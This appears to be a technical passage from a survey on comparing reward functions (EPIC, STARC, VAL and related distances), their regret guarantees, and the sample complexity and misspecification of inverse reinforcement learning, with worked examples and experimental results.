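EPIC's bound covers only optimal policies, but training usually stops at a policy that is merely better than the one before. Skalse and colleagues therefore consider every pair of policies. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for a policy's expected return under the true reward R₁ and the learned reward R₂. Suppose that training on R₂ replaces π₁ with a policy π₂ that scores at least as well under R₂. The normalized regret is

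[J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂)] / [max J₁ − min J₁],

where the denominator is the difference between the best and worst possible returns under R₁. The worst-case regret W is the largest value of this ratio over all such pairs.

The A, C, B reward from the nine-cell world shows the difference between the two kinds of regret. Its optimal policy goes to A, so the regret between optimal policies is zero. But a policy that goes to A with probability 5/9 and to B with probability 4/9 has a return of 5.4 under the learned reward and 7.4 under the true one. A policy that always goes to C also has a learned return of 5.4, but its true return is 0.9. Replacing the first policy with the second loses 6.5 in true return out of a possible range of 9, so W is 0.72.

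A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that W ≤ U·d for every pair of rewards, so a small distance guarantees low worst-case regret. It is complete if there is a constant L above zero such that W ≥ L·d, so a large distance guarantees that some policy change causes high regret. Completeness also requires a distance of zero between any two rewards that each give all policies the same return. The constants may depend on the environment but not on the rewards.

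Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC metric is sound and complete if the environment is finite and the agent can reach every state. Their proofs use a policy's occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy makes each transition, with later transitions discounted. The policy's return is the sum of each transition's reward times its entry in the list. A reward is therefore a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and the achievable measures form a solid shape with flat faces. To prove completeness, Skalse and colleagues fit a small ball inside this shape and choose two opposite points on it that have equal returns under R₂. The larger the angle between the rewards, the more the true returns of the policies at those points differ.

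*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same geometry to explain why the true return can rise and then fall as training on an imperfect reward continues. If the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees, moving straight in the direction of the learned reward also increases the true return. Once the policy reaches a face of the shape, it has to move along that face. The true return can then fall only if the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the learned reward and the line perpendicular to the face. A small distance between the rewards makes such a fall less likely.

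If two distances d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete, each is at most a constant multiple of the other, because L₁·d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂·d₂ and the same holds with the two swapped. But two distances that agree to within a factor of three can still put candidates in different orders, so Skalse and colleagues' conclusion that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics is too strong for ranking rewards. In their experiments, the correlation with regret varied considerably between STARC metrics.

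### Why EPIC is neither sound nor complete

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment. Their proof takes two opposite rewards, shrinks them, and adds the same large S'-redistribution to both. The canonicalized rewards become almost identical, but the two rewards still rank policies in opposite orders. The pair with the shared reward of 10,000 has this structure. Even with matching distributions over all 18 triples, its EPIC distance is only about 0.0009, but optimizing the second reward loses the entire range of returns under the first. VAL ignores the impossible triple and gives the pair the maximum L2 distance of 2.

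This does not contradict EPIC's bound, because with matching distributions ‖R_A‖₂ includes the 10,000 and is about 2,400. Skalse and colleagues argue that regret should be compared with the range of achievable returns rather than with this norm, since a loss of 30 is serious if 30 is all the agent could have earned. Their comparison is the better choice for judging a reward in a known environment.

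To show that EPIC is not complete, they use two rewards that are zero except when the agent takes one particular action in one particular state. One reward gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and a small positive amount if it moves to a second state. The other reward swaps these two values. If the action can lead to at least one of these outcomes, a policy earns more under both rewards by taking it more often. If it can't, all policies tie. The two rewards therefore rank policies identically in every environment, but neither is a scaled and shaped version of the other. With three states, two actions, equal weights, and the small amount set to 0.1, their EPIC distance is 0.64, close to the 0.71 of unrelated rewards.

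### Guarantees across unknown dynamics

EPIC has an advantage when the deployment environment is unknown. Skalse and colleagues proved a more general version of its bound, which holds for any pair of policies and has a constant that doesn't depend on the dynamics. A STARC distance and its constants are specific to one environment. In the wet-floor example, the reward of −10 for arriving and 80 for slipping has a STARC distance of zero from the true reward, but that distance doesn't show what happens once the floor dries.

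Gleave and colleagues also argue that no distance can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments. If the next state is random regardless of the agent's action and rewards depend only on states, all policies have the same expected return, so regret is zero for every pair of rewards. A distance meant to apply in every environment therefore cannot be complete in all of them. This is a good defense of EPIC against the general criticism that it is incomplete, but it does not justify the distance of 0.64, because the two rewards in that pair are equivalent under all dynamics.

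### When a ranking by distance proves a ranking by regret

Suppose that a researcher measures the distances d₁ and d₂ from the true reward to two candidates, using a sound and complete metric. The first candidate's worst-case regret is at most U·d₁, and the second's is at least L·d₂. The first is certain to have lower worst-case regret if U·d₁ is below L·d₂. If d₁ and d₂ are estimates with errors of at most ε₁ and ε₂, the condition becomes

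U(d₁ + ε₁) < L(d₂ − ε₂).

Even without estimation error, d₂ must be more than U/L times d₁. Skalse and colleagues prove that the constants U and L exist but don't report their values for any environment. The values are easy to calculate for an agent that repeatedly chooses among three actions and always returns to the same state. With a uniformly random policy, VAL subtracts the average reward of the three actions from each action's reward. If the metric uses the L2 norm and L2 distance, the best constants are U = 2/√3 ≈ 1.15 and L = 0.5, so d₂ must be more than about 2.3 times d₁.

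In this tiny world, distances of 0.30 and 0.33 don't establish which worst-case regret is larger, however many transitions the researcher samples. To establish the order when d₁ is 0.30, d₂ has to be above 0.69, or above 0.76 if each estimate can be off by up to 0.02. Most of the required gap comes from the constants, and only a small part comes from the sampling errors.

A ranking that fails this test can still be correct. The constants must hold for every pair of rewards, including exact opposites, so they are pessimistic for any particular comparison. In a small environment, a researcher could instead compute W directly for each candidate.

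EPIC has no constant L, so it provides no such certificate. An EPIC distance can bound the closer candidate's regret, but it cannot show that the farther candidate is worse.

### Low average error with high regret

Researchers often report a learned reward's average error on held-out data instead of a distance. Steps 2 and 3 of EPIC's proof also apply to this error. If the mean absolute error over the data distribution is e, the regret between optimal policies is at most 2Ke/(1 − γ). For a fixed data distribution that includes every transition, K is finite, so a low enough error guarantees low regret.

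The guarantee fails if the researcher sets the acceptable error without considering the data. In the nine-cell world, suppose a learned reward equals the true one except that it gives 20 for entering C instead of 1. The agent goes to C, and its regret is 8.1. If moves into C make up a share p of the data, the mean error is 19p, so a small enough p makes the error arbitrarily small without changing the regret. At p = 0.00005, the error is below 0.001, but K is at least 20,000 and the upper bound on regret is at least 380.

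Optimization makes such cases likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of training language models on human preferences, describes how a policy can concentrate on the responses whose rewards the reward model overestimates most.

One remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new policy's behavior. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives an error bound for ordinary reward modeling and extends it to this kind of importance weighting. The weights are ratios of new to old probabilities, so the largest possible weight is K. In the worst case, n weighted examples are about as informative as n/K unweighted ones. Weighting also can't make up for responses that are missing from the data.

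High regret can also occur with unlimited data. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies people who judge a state partly by what it leads to. In its main example, the reward is 0 in state 1, −1 in state 2 and M in state 3. The agent can stay in state 1 or try to move to state 2, an attempt that succeeds with probability ε. From state 2, it can stay or move to state 3, which returns it to state 1.

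The best policy always tries to move and earns an average reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The learned reward that minimizes the training loss equals the optimal value function plus a constant, so it gives state 2 a high reward because state 3 comes next. If M is larger than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), the policy that maximizes this learned reward stays in state 2 forever and earns −1 per step. With ε = 0.5 and M = 10, the best policy earns 2.25 per step. The training loss does not reveal this failure, but a reward distance would, because the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.34 with equal weight on all triples.

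With limited data, some regret is unavoidable whatever the learning method. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves this for a family of problems in which the learner must choose between two actions in many situations. In each situation, a hidden sign determines which action is better, and flipping one sign changes the distribution of the data too little for any learner to detect it reliably. For every learner, some true reward in this family gives an expected regret of at least a quarter of the maximum, and a probability of at least one in eight that the regret is at least an eighth of the maximum.

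## How finite demonstrations add error in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a limited number of expert demonstrations, so the learned reward contains errors before anyone measures its distance from the true reward. Comparing the two rewards on more transitions does not reduce these errors, and some would remain even with unlimited demonstrations.

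### The feasible set

A reward is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it. The feasible set contains all such rewards.

Consider a world with two states, a hall and a kitchen. In each room the agent can stay or move to the other room, and γ is 0.9. The expert always goes to the kitchen and stays there. Each of these rewards is zero except where stated, and each makes the expert's policy optimal:

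- 1 for staying in the kitchen
- 1 for any action taken in the kitchen
- −1 for staying in the hall
- −1 for leaving the kitchen
- 0 for everything

The demonstrations rule out some rewards, such as one that gives 1 for moving from the hall to the kitchen and 0 for everything else, because the expert would then walk back and forth between the two rooms. But if the expert always acts the same way in the same room, one visit to each room reveals the whole policy, and further demonstrations add no information.

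Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that generates every feasible reward. With discounting, it becomes

R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(S')] − F(s, a).

V can be any function of states. F(s, a) is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any penalty of zero or more for those the expert never takes. The first two terms are potential shaping with the potential −V, averaged over next states. Apart from changes that a STARC metric ignores, a feasible reward is therefore a list of penalties for the actions the expert avoids. A reward of 1 for staying in the kitchen is equivalent to penalties of 0.9 for staying in the hall and 1.9 for leaving the kitchen. The demonstrations show that the expert avoids both actions, but not how bad each one is.

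These penalties can make a large difference. With VAL, a uniformly random policy and equal weight on the four state-action pairs, the Pearson distance between a reward of −1 for staying in the hall and a reward of −1 for leaving the kitchen is 0.83, which is greater than the 0.71 between unrelated rewards.

An expert who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who always acts optimally, provided that mistakes that lose more reward are less frequent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, discuss two standard models of such an expert, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. Under either model, all rewards that fit the expert's exact policy differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution, so their STARC distance is zero. This holds only if the expert behaves as the model assumes.

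### The distance between two feasible sets

Most theoretical work asks how many samples an algorithm needs to estimate the whole feasible set. The usual measure of error is the Hausdorff distance between the true set T and the estimated set T̂:

max{ sup over R in T of inf over R̂ in T̂ of d(R, R̂), sup over R̂ in T̂ of inf over R in T of d(R, R̂) }.

This is the largest gap between a reward in either set and the nearest reward in the other. Both directions are needed because an estimated set containing only the zero reward, which is always feasible, would make the second term zero but miss every other feasible reward.

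Suppose the demonstrations never show the hall, and the program wrongly guesses that the expert would stay there. Let all rewards lie between −1 and 1, and let d be the largest difference between two rewards on any state-action pair. The Hausdorff distance between the two reward sets under d is then 1, attained by the reward that gives −1 for staying in the hall and 1 for everything else. The distance can't be larger, because both sets contain the zero reward and no reward is more than 1 away from it.

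After one visit to each room, the Hausdorff distance falls to zero, yet the reward an algorithm picks from the set can still be at a Pearson distance of 0.83 from the true reward. Metelli and colleagues list the link between the error in the set and the error in a single selected reward as an open question.

### How many samples the feasible set requires

In the results below, S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The error must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

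Metelli and colleagues assume that the program can query any state and action, and that each query returns a random next state and the expert's action. They measure the distance between two rewards by their largest difference, as in the example above. Their lower bound on the number of queries is proportional to H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε², and sampling every state and action equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. If the dynamics are the same at every step, H² replaces H³.

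Part of this sample requirement comes from estimating the whole set. In a 2021 paper led by Metelli and a 2022 paper by Lindner and colleagues, the number of samples needed is proportional to SA, without the extra factor of S, because these papers track only one reference reward in each set. For a single reward, the program needs accurate averages of one value function, but the Hausdorff distance allows for the worst possible reward, so the program has to estimate the full distribution of next states.

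The upper and lower bounds can be far apart even when their rates match. For a problem with 9 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, unchanging dynamics, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the published constants give a lower bound of about 3,600 queries and an upper bound of about 480 million. The theorems show that halving ε takes about four times as many samples, but they are little help in deciding how many to collect.

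*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) drops the assumption that the program can query any state. It measures the difference between the values that two rewards assign to a policy, averaged over the states the policy visits. It also pairs rewards that have the same V and F in the formula, which is a stricter comparison than the Hausdorff distance. The table gives the rates for the full feasible set, omitting constants and most logarithms.

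| Data | Samples that suffice | Distance between rewards | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries anywhere | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² | Largest difference in reward | Same rate |
| Exploration from the start state | H⁴S²A/ε² | Largest difference in value over all policies | H³SA·min(S, A)/ε² |
| Fixed dataset | H⁴S²C/ε² | Difference in value for one policy | H²SC·min(S, A)/ε² |

In the last row, C measures how much more often certain states and actions occur under the chosen policy than in the dataset. If the program receives only the expert's choices, the results for exploration and fixed datasets also require that the expert never takes an action with a tiny but positive probability, because such a probability would be hard to tell from zero.

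Ignoring powers of H, the last two rates match their lower bounds only when there are at least as many actions as states. Most environments have far more states than actions. On a 20 by 20 grid with 4 actions, the gap is a factor of 100.

Zhao and colleagues also subtract a safety margin from each estimated reward so that it never exceeds the reward it is paired with. An optimal policy for the estimate then loses at most ε under the paired reward. However, nobody knows which V and F belong to the true reward, or can therefore identify which estimate has this guarantee for the true task.

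A fixed dataset raises a further problem if it omits some states or actions. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove in *Offline Inverse RL* that no amount of such data identifies the feasible set, because the missing dynamics help determine which rewards belong to it. Their algorithms instead estimate a smaller set of rewards that are feasible whatever the missing dynamics are, and a larger set of those feasible under at least one possible version of the missing dynamics.

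In this analysis, the number of expert trajectories needed does not depend on ε if a separate dataset covers the dynamics, because the demonstrations only have to show each action the expert takes. If the expert takes a particular action in a particular state in 1% of trajectories, about 300 trajectories will include it at least once with 95% probability. Only the dynamics dataset has to grow in proportion to 1/ε².

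### Ignoring shaping and scale

None of the distances in these theorems ignores shaping and scale. Lazzati and colleagues divide the difference between two rewards by the larger of their maximum rewards, which allows for unbounded rewards. But R and 10R can still be 0.9 apart per step on a scale from 0 to 2.

With a STARC metric, the required number of samples would no longer depend on ε. The papers do not derive this result, but it follows from the formula for feasible rewards, in which the dynamics appear only in the shaping term V(s) − γE[V(S')]. A program can write this term as V(s) − γV(s') on each transition without estimating the dynamics, so it only has to estimate which actions the expert avoids. If the demonstrations cover every state, the estimated set becomes exactly right, up to shaping and scale, once they have shown every action the expert takes. Computing the STARC distance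 itself still requires samples from the dynamics.

This makes the sampling problem easier but leaves the penalties undetermined. Many algorithms therefore restrict the rewards they consider, for example to those that depend only on the state. Metelli and colleagues show that such a restriction can make the feasible set extremely sensitive to errors in the dynamics. In one example, the expert's preferred action leads to a good state slightly more than half the time and otherwise to a bad one. If the estimated probability is slightly below half, the estimate implies that the expert prefers the bad state. The Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated feasible sets is then at least 1, however small the error in the probability.

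### Large state spaces

Estimating the feasible set becomes impractical when there are many states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that the required number of expert samples grows at least in proportion to the number of states, S, even when the rewards and dynamics are linear in a few known features. They propose instead estimating how suboptimal the expert would be under a given reward, which they call (non)compatibility. It is zero for feasible rewards and small for rewards that almost explain the expert's behavior.

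When states are listed individually, their exploration method achieves the best possible rate for this task, H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With d known features and linear dynamics, it needs about H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² exploration episodes, regardless of the number of states. They have no matching lower bound for the linear case. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the method to suboptimal experts and obtains the same rates.

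Compatibility is easier to estimate because it depends only on how far the expert's behavior is from optimal under a given reward. In an example from the 2024 paper, the expert chooses among a muffin, a cake and a soup, with true rewards of 1, 0.99 and −1. One candidate reward assigns them 0.99, 1 and −1, and another assigns them 0.99, −1 and 1. The expert's choice of the muffin is 0.01 below optimal under both candidates, so they are equally compatible, but their Pearson distances from the true reward are 0.004 and 0.87. Compatibility can therefore rule out bad explanations of the behavior, but ranking the remaining ones still requires a reward distance.

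### Adding demonstrators and environments

Different demonstrations can reduce the ambiguity that more of the same demonstrations would leave unchanged. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators. Someone sets a limit on how suboptimal each demonstrator is, and the algorithm keeps only the rewards consistent with every limit.

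A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if the declared limit is below α/n, where n is the number of state-action pairs already seen and α is the share of time the new demonstrator spends outside them. With 20 pairs seen and α = 0.3, this guarantee requires a limit below 0.015. That is less strict than it sounds, because the rewards must add up to 1 across all state-action pairs.

Kim and colleagues also bound how suboptimal an ideal demonstrator could be under any reward their method keeps. They construct datasets that make this bound arbitrarily small, but on which maximum-entropy and ranking-based methods still choose a reward that makes the ideal behavior suboptimal by a fixed amount. However, their method always keeps a constant reward, so it also needs a rule for choosing among the rewards it keeps.

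Changing the environment can reveal how bad the avoided actions are. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments produce a reward that works in any other. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the algorithm choose the environment for each round of demonstrations. The algorithm first cycles through all the environments, then picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in any of these environments is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

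The guarantee assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert's degree of randomness is known. If the expert departs from the assumed model, the bound gains a term proportional to the expert's suboptimality, and more rounds do not remove it.

### A wrong model of the demonstrator

Every inverse reinforcement learning algorithm assumes some relation between the expert's reward and behavior. Skalse and Abate use a STARC metric to measure how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when this assumption is wrong. They halve the L2 distance so that it ranges from 0 to 1 and matches the Pearson distance for rewards with a mean of zero.

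A model is ε-robust to a certain kind of demonstrator if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one. For Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, ε-robustness requires the demonstrator to behave exactly as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true reward. If the model assumes a perfectly optimal expert, no guarantee is possible below a certain ε in almost any environment, because the feasible rewards are too far apart.

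The discount shows how a small mistake can cause a large error. In the two-room world, take the reward of 1 for staying in the kitchen, and add or subtract potential shaping with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 100 in the kitchen:

| | Stay in hall | Hall to kitchen | Stay in kitchen | Kitchen to hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping added | 0 | 90 | −9 | −100 |
| Shaping subtracted | 0 | −90 | 11 | 100 |

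An expert with a discount of 0.9 behaves identically under both rewards, going to the kitchen and staying there. Suppose a researcher assumes a discount of 0.95 and will also train the agent with it. At that discount, the optimal policy is to stay in the hall under the first reward and to go to the kitchen under the second. The distance between the two rewards under VAL is 0.99, so by the triangle inequality, any reward the algorithm infers is at least 0.49 from one of them.

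Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount or the assumed dynamics, however small, rules out guaranteeing a distance below 0.5. On the wet floor described earlier, a reward of 328 for reaching A and −1,272 for slipping averages 8 if the agent reaches A 80% of the time, but −8 if it reaches A 79% of the time. They describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, which is a little strong, since it corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

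These worst cases require extreme rewards. If the researcher assumed a discount of 0.901 instead of 0.95, the potential in the two-room example would have to be 50 times larger to have a similar effect, which would put rewards in the thousands. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of these results, as long as the true reward still satisfies the restriction. Experimental evidence is more encouraging: a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, cited in Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found that wrong models of behavior can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the model improves.

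Using the wrong temperature, the parameter that sets how random the expert is, only rescales the inferred reward, so it doesn't add error under a STARC metric. It does matter in the analysis by Villin and colleagues, because their measure of loss also rewards randomness and therefore depends on the reward's scale.

Small errors in the observed policy can be just as serious. Suppose an expert who fits the maximum causal entropy model goes to the kitchen, or stays there, 51% of the time. If the observed rate is 49% in both rooms, the inferred reward is the exact opposite of the true one, at a distance of 1. With 100 observations per room, both rates fall below 50% in about one dataset in seven. More demonstrations would solve the problem for this expert, but some other expert is always closer to indifference, so no fixed number works for every expert. Skalse and Abate prove a general version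 of this result for all continuous models of behavior.

### What this does to rankings

Suppose two algorithms both identify the expert's policy in the two-room world perfectly. One assigns equal penalties to the two actions the expert avoids, while the other penalizes only leaving the kitchen. The Pearson distances under VAL depend on which feasible reward happens to be the true one:

| True reward | Equal penalties | Penalty for leaving only |
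|---|---|---|
| 1 for staying in the kitchen | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| −1 for staying in the hall | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| −1 for leaving the kitchen | 0.67 | 0 |

The first algorithm ranks higher in the first two rows and lower in the third, although the demonstrations are the same in all three. It would also rank higher in the first two if it had one observation of each room and the other algorithm had a million. The ranking depends on how each algorithm picks a reward from the feasible set, not on how well it learned from the data. This error adds to the variation between training runs.

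It is hard to avoid choosing a rule for handling the feasible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing methods into those that accept any feasible reward, those that guard against the worst one and those that average over a prior distribution. Even a uniform prior over all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some expert policies more likely than others. Lazzati and Metelli propose a prior that treats policies equally, and then use the average of the feasible rewards. This is a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but another rule will still do better for some true rewards.

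A benchmark with one true reward per task therefore favors algorithms whose selection rule happens to suit that reward. Its builders could test for this by keeping the demonstrations fixed and replacing the true reward with other feasible ones, as in the table. They could also vary how the demonstrator behaves. If all demonstrations come from a maximum causal entropy model, an algorithm that assumes this model has an advantage it may lose on human data. For example, people often discount the future hyperbolically, so their impatience falls as the delay grows, while the standard models assume a constant discount rate.

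## Experiments on synthetic rewards with a known answer

A researcher who writes both reward functions by hand often knows the correct distance in advance. A shaped copy of a reward should be at distance 0 from the original, and the same reward with its sign reversed should be at the maximum distance. In a small environment, the researcher can also find the optimal policies and compare each distance with regret. Both designs show an estimate's error, but they leave out the errors that reward learning adds.

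### Equivalent rewards in PointMass

Gleave and colleagues wrote five rewards for PointMass, where an agent accelerates along a line to reach the origin. The sparse reward is 1 within 0.05 of the origin and 0 elsewhere. The dense reward adds potential shaping based on the distance from the origin. Both come with and without a penalty on squared acceleration. The fifth reward is based on the negative distance from the origin.

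The EPIC distance between equivalent sparse and dense rewards was less than 0.001 for each pair. For one of these pairs, the NPEC distance was 0.58 and the ERC distance was 0.56. ERC fails because the agent starts at a random position, so shaping adds a different amount to each episode's return. An ERC distance of 0.56 means that the two rewards' returns have a correlation of only 0.37.

NPEC's error comes from its search for the nearest equivalent reward. In a three-by-three gridworld, where NPEC needs no search, it gave similar results to EPIC. In HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated running tasks with more dimensions, many NPEC estimates exceeded 1, the largest value the distance can take.

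EPIC's estimate cancels shaping exactly at any batch size, so its success on equivalent rewards here is a check of the program's arithmetic, not of its sampling error. In PointMaze, the estimated distance from the true reward to itself was 0.00006 on random rollouts instead of zero. Rounding probably caused this, because the square root in the Pearson distance magnifies small errors. A correlation that is too low by seven billionths is enough to produce this distance.

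### Precision of the estimates

For the 25 PointMass comparisons whose running times appear earlier, the 95% intervals had these widths:

| Method | Widest interval | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, batches of 4,096 | 0.023 | 0.0086 |
| EPIC, batches of 32,768 | 0.0056 | 0.0023 |
| ERC | 0.016 | 0.0053 |
| NPEC | 0.316 | 0.066 |

The quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds and NPEC took more than eight hours, yet EPIC's widest interval was 14 times narrower than NPEC's. However, the quick version used only three runs, so its intervals are probably too narrow. ERC's intervals are also narrow, even though its estimate for the equivalent pair is off by 0.56, because resampling episodes cannot reveal an error that shaping causes in every sample.

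The worst-case bound derived earlier for the averaging batch was 0.24 with 32,768 pairs. The widest interval from the full version of EPIC is only ±0.003 around the mean of 30 runs, or about ±0.015 for a single run.

The bound is so much looser partly because it covers the worst case, but mainly because the averaging batch causes no error at all for these five rewards. Apart from shaping, which cancels, each has the form f(s) − c·a², where f depends only on the state, a is the acceleration and c is the weight of the penalty. Let m be the mean squared acceleration in the averaging batch. The average reward for leaving any state s is f(s) − c·m, so the canonicalized reward is

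f(s) − c·a² + γ(f(s') − c·m) − (f(s) − c·m) = γf(s') − c·a² + (1 − γ)c·m.

The last term is the same for every transition, so it doesn't affect the Pearson distance, and a batch of four pairs would work as well as one of 32,768. The bound must also cover rewards that depend on particular combinations of states, like the reward for going from room 2 to room 3 in the three-room world.

All the uncertainty in the PointMass intervals therefore comes from the comparison batch. If the values were independent and roughly normal, the standard-error formula would give an interval no wider than 0.0015 for the mean of 30 runs. The widest measured interval is almost four times that, probably because the sparse reward is zero on most transitions and consecutive steps are similar.

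PointMass therefore does not test the averaging batch, and estimates might be less precise for more complicated rewards. The narrow intervals for the neural-network rewards in PointMaze are somewhat reassuring. But according to Wulfe and colleagues, the 30 seeds drew different subsamples of a single dataset. If so, the intervals do not include any variation from collecting the data.

### Noisy and unrelated rewards

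Wulfe and colleagues also compared a true reward with a shaped copy in the bouncing-balls environment and a modified version of Reacher. EPIC, DARD, and DARD with a learned transition model all gave a distance of 0.00 in both environments. Without canonicalization, the Pearson distance on random rollouts was 0.64 in the bouncing-balls environment and 0.37 in Reacher.

They then made the shaped copy return random noise (mean 0, standard deviation 1) on impossible transitions, which has no effect on what any policy earns. DARD still gave a distance of 0.00, but on random rollouts EPIC gave 0.64 with the balls and 0.53 in Reacher.

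The noise almost vanishes when averaged over 32,768 draws, so it does not cause this error directly. The canonicalizing averages of the noisy reward are also close to zero, so they contain no information about the potential, and the shaping stays in the reward. This is why EPIC's distance with the balls equals the distance without canonicalization. Whether 0.64 is wrong depends on whether differences on impossible transitions should count.

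DARD's cross term includes slightly impossible transitions, and noise on those would have raised its distance above the perfect 0.00 it scored. The program's test for impossible transitions must therefore have classed them as possible, so the experiment did not test the weakness that Skalse and colleagues criticize.

Unrelated rewards provide another check, since their EPIC distance should be about 0.71. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the median EPIC distance between random rewards and the reference reward averaged 0.65 over ten robot-manipulation tasks and 0.74 over four tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. These values imply correlations of about 0.16 and −0.10. With 1,024 independent transitions, the standard error of one distance estimate would be only 0.011, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the differences from 0.71. The random rewards may have had a weak but real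 correlation with the reference on the rollouts used, which came from competent policies. Benchmark designers should therefore measure the distance for random rewards instead of assuming it is 0.71.

### Distances computed without sampling

A distance can predict regret poorly even when it is computed exactly. Skalse and colleagues studied this in 192 random environments, each with 32 states and 4 actions, where each action could lead to about five states. They made each reward by drawing a random number for each of the 4,096 triples of state, action and next state, then made some of the rewards sparse and rescaled or shaped others.

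Two rewards drawn this way are almost always nearly unrelated. To get a wider range of distances, they took 16 steps along the line from one reward R₁ to another reward R₂ and compared R₁ with the reward at each step. With 16 lines in each environment, this gave 49,152 pairs. They computed 223 measures for every pair, covering almost all combinations of six canonicalizations, seven normalizations and six distances, plus the regret.

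Regret in this study is the loss from swapping the optimal policies of the two rewards, divided by the range of possible returns and averaged over both directions. This differs from the worst-case regret in the STARC theorems. It is also somewhat noisy, because each return is an average over 32 simulated episodes, one from each starting state. The noise lowers every measure's correlation with regret by the same factor, so it does not favor any of them.

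The next table shows the correlation between distance and regret when both the normalization and the distance use the L2 norm. In the last column, the norm weights each triple by its probability in the environment, so impossible transitions hardly count.

| Canonicalization | Unweighted | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 |
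| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.845 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.856 |

In the unweighted column, removing shaping raises the correlation from 0.62 to about 0.78, whichever method is used. VAL also removes S'-redistribution, which raises the correlation to 0.86. Across all choices of norm, VAL did better than EPIC in 40 of 42 cases.

Part of VAL's advantage comes from how the study treats impossible transitions. About 84% of the triples in these environments practically never occur, yet each has a random reward that the unweighted versions of EPIC and DARD count in full. People who use EPIC usually compare rewards on rollouts, which contain only possible transitions, so the weighted column is closer to normal practice. VAL's lead over EPIC shrinks from 0.078 in the unweighted column to 0.033 in the weighted one.

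The norm can matter as much as the canonicalization. With L1 norms, which use absolute values instead of squares, VAL reached a correlation of 0.873. DARD reached 0.861 with one combination of L1 norms, slightly above VAL with L2 norms. One version of EPIC based on the largest single values reached only 0.052.

Yu and colleagues describe DARD as more predictive than EPIC, but the unweighted correlations differ by only 0.004, which is less than the standard error of each correlation (about 0.007 if the 3,072 lines are independent observations). However, the study does not fairly test DARD's main purpose, because it contains no learned rewards.

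If distance and regret were jointly normal, EPIC would put two reward pairs drawn at random from the study in the wrong order about 22% of the time, and VAL about 17%, even with no sampling error.

These percentages do not apply to candidates for the same task. Each true reward R₁ has only 16 candidates, all on the line between R₁ and R₂. The canonicalizations are linear, and with L2 norms the distance depends only on the angle between two canonicalized rewards. This angle keeps growing as the candidate moves from R₁ toward R₂, so the L2 versions of EPIC, DARD and VAL all rank the 16 candidates identically. That order agrees with the regret under R₁, which can't fall as the candidate gives less weight to R₁.

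The correlations therefore measure how consistently a given distance corresponds to a given regret, mostly across different tasks, but they don't establish whether VAL would rank competing rewards for one task better than EPIC. Testing that would require several candidates that differ from the same true reward in different directions.

### Estimates of VAL in Reacher

Skalse and colleagues also estimated a VAL distance from samples, using the original version of Reacher. The true reward is the negative distance from the robot's fingertip to a target, minus a penalty for large actions. They compared this reward with four others: a shaped copy, a reward that adds a second, less important target, a random reward, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

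The experiments used the L2 version of the distance, which runs from 0 to 2. If d is the distance and ρ the correlation, then ρ = 1 − d²/2, because VAL's output averages zero over the actions in each state when the policy is uniformly random. The last column uses this formula to convert the estimated distances to correlations.

| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimated distance | Implied correlation |
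|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0.897 | 0.60 |
| Second target added | Small | 1.257 | 0.21 |
| Random | About 1.41 | 1.378 | 0.05 |
| Sign reversed | 2 | 1.706 | −0.46 |

The order is as expected, but the distances are far off. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate adds up absolute values, which turns all noise into a positive contribution. This could explain why the first distance is too large, but not why the last one is too small.

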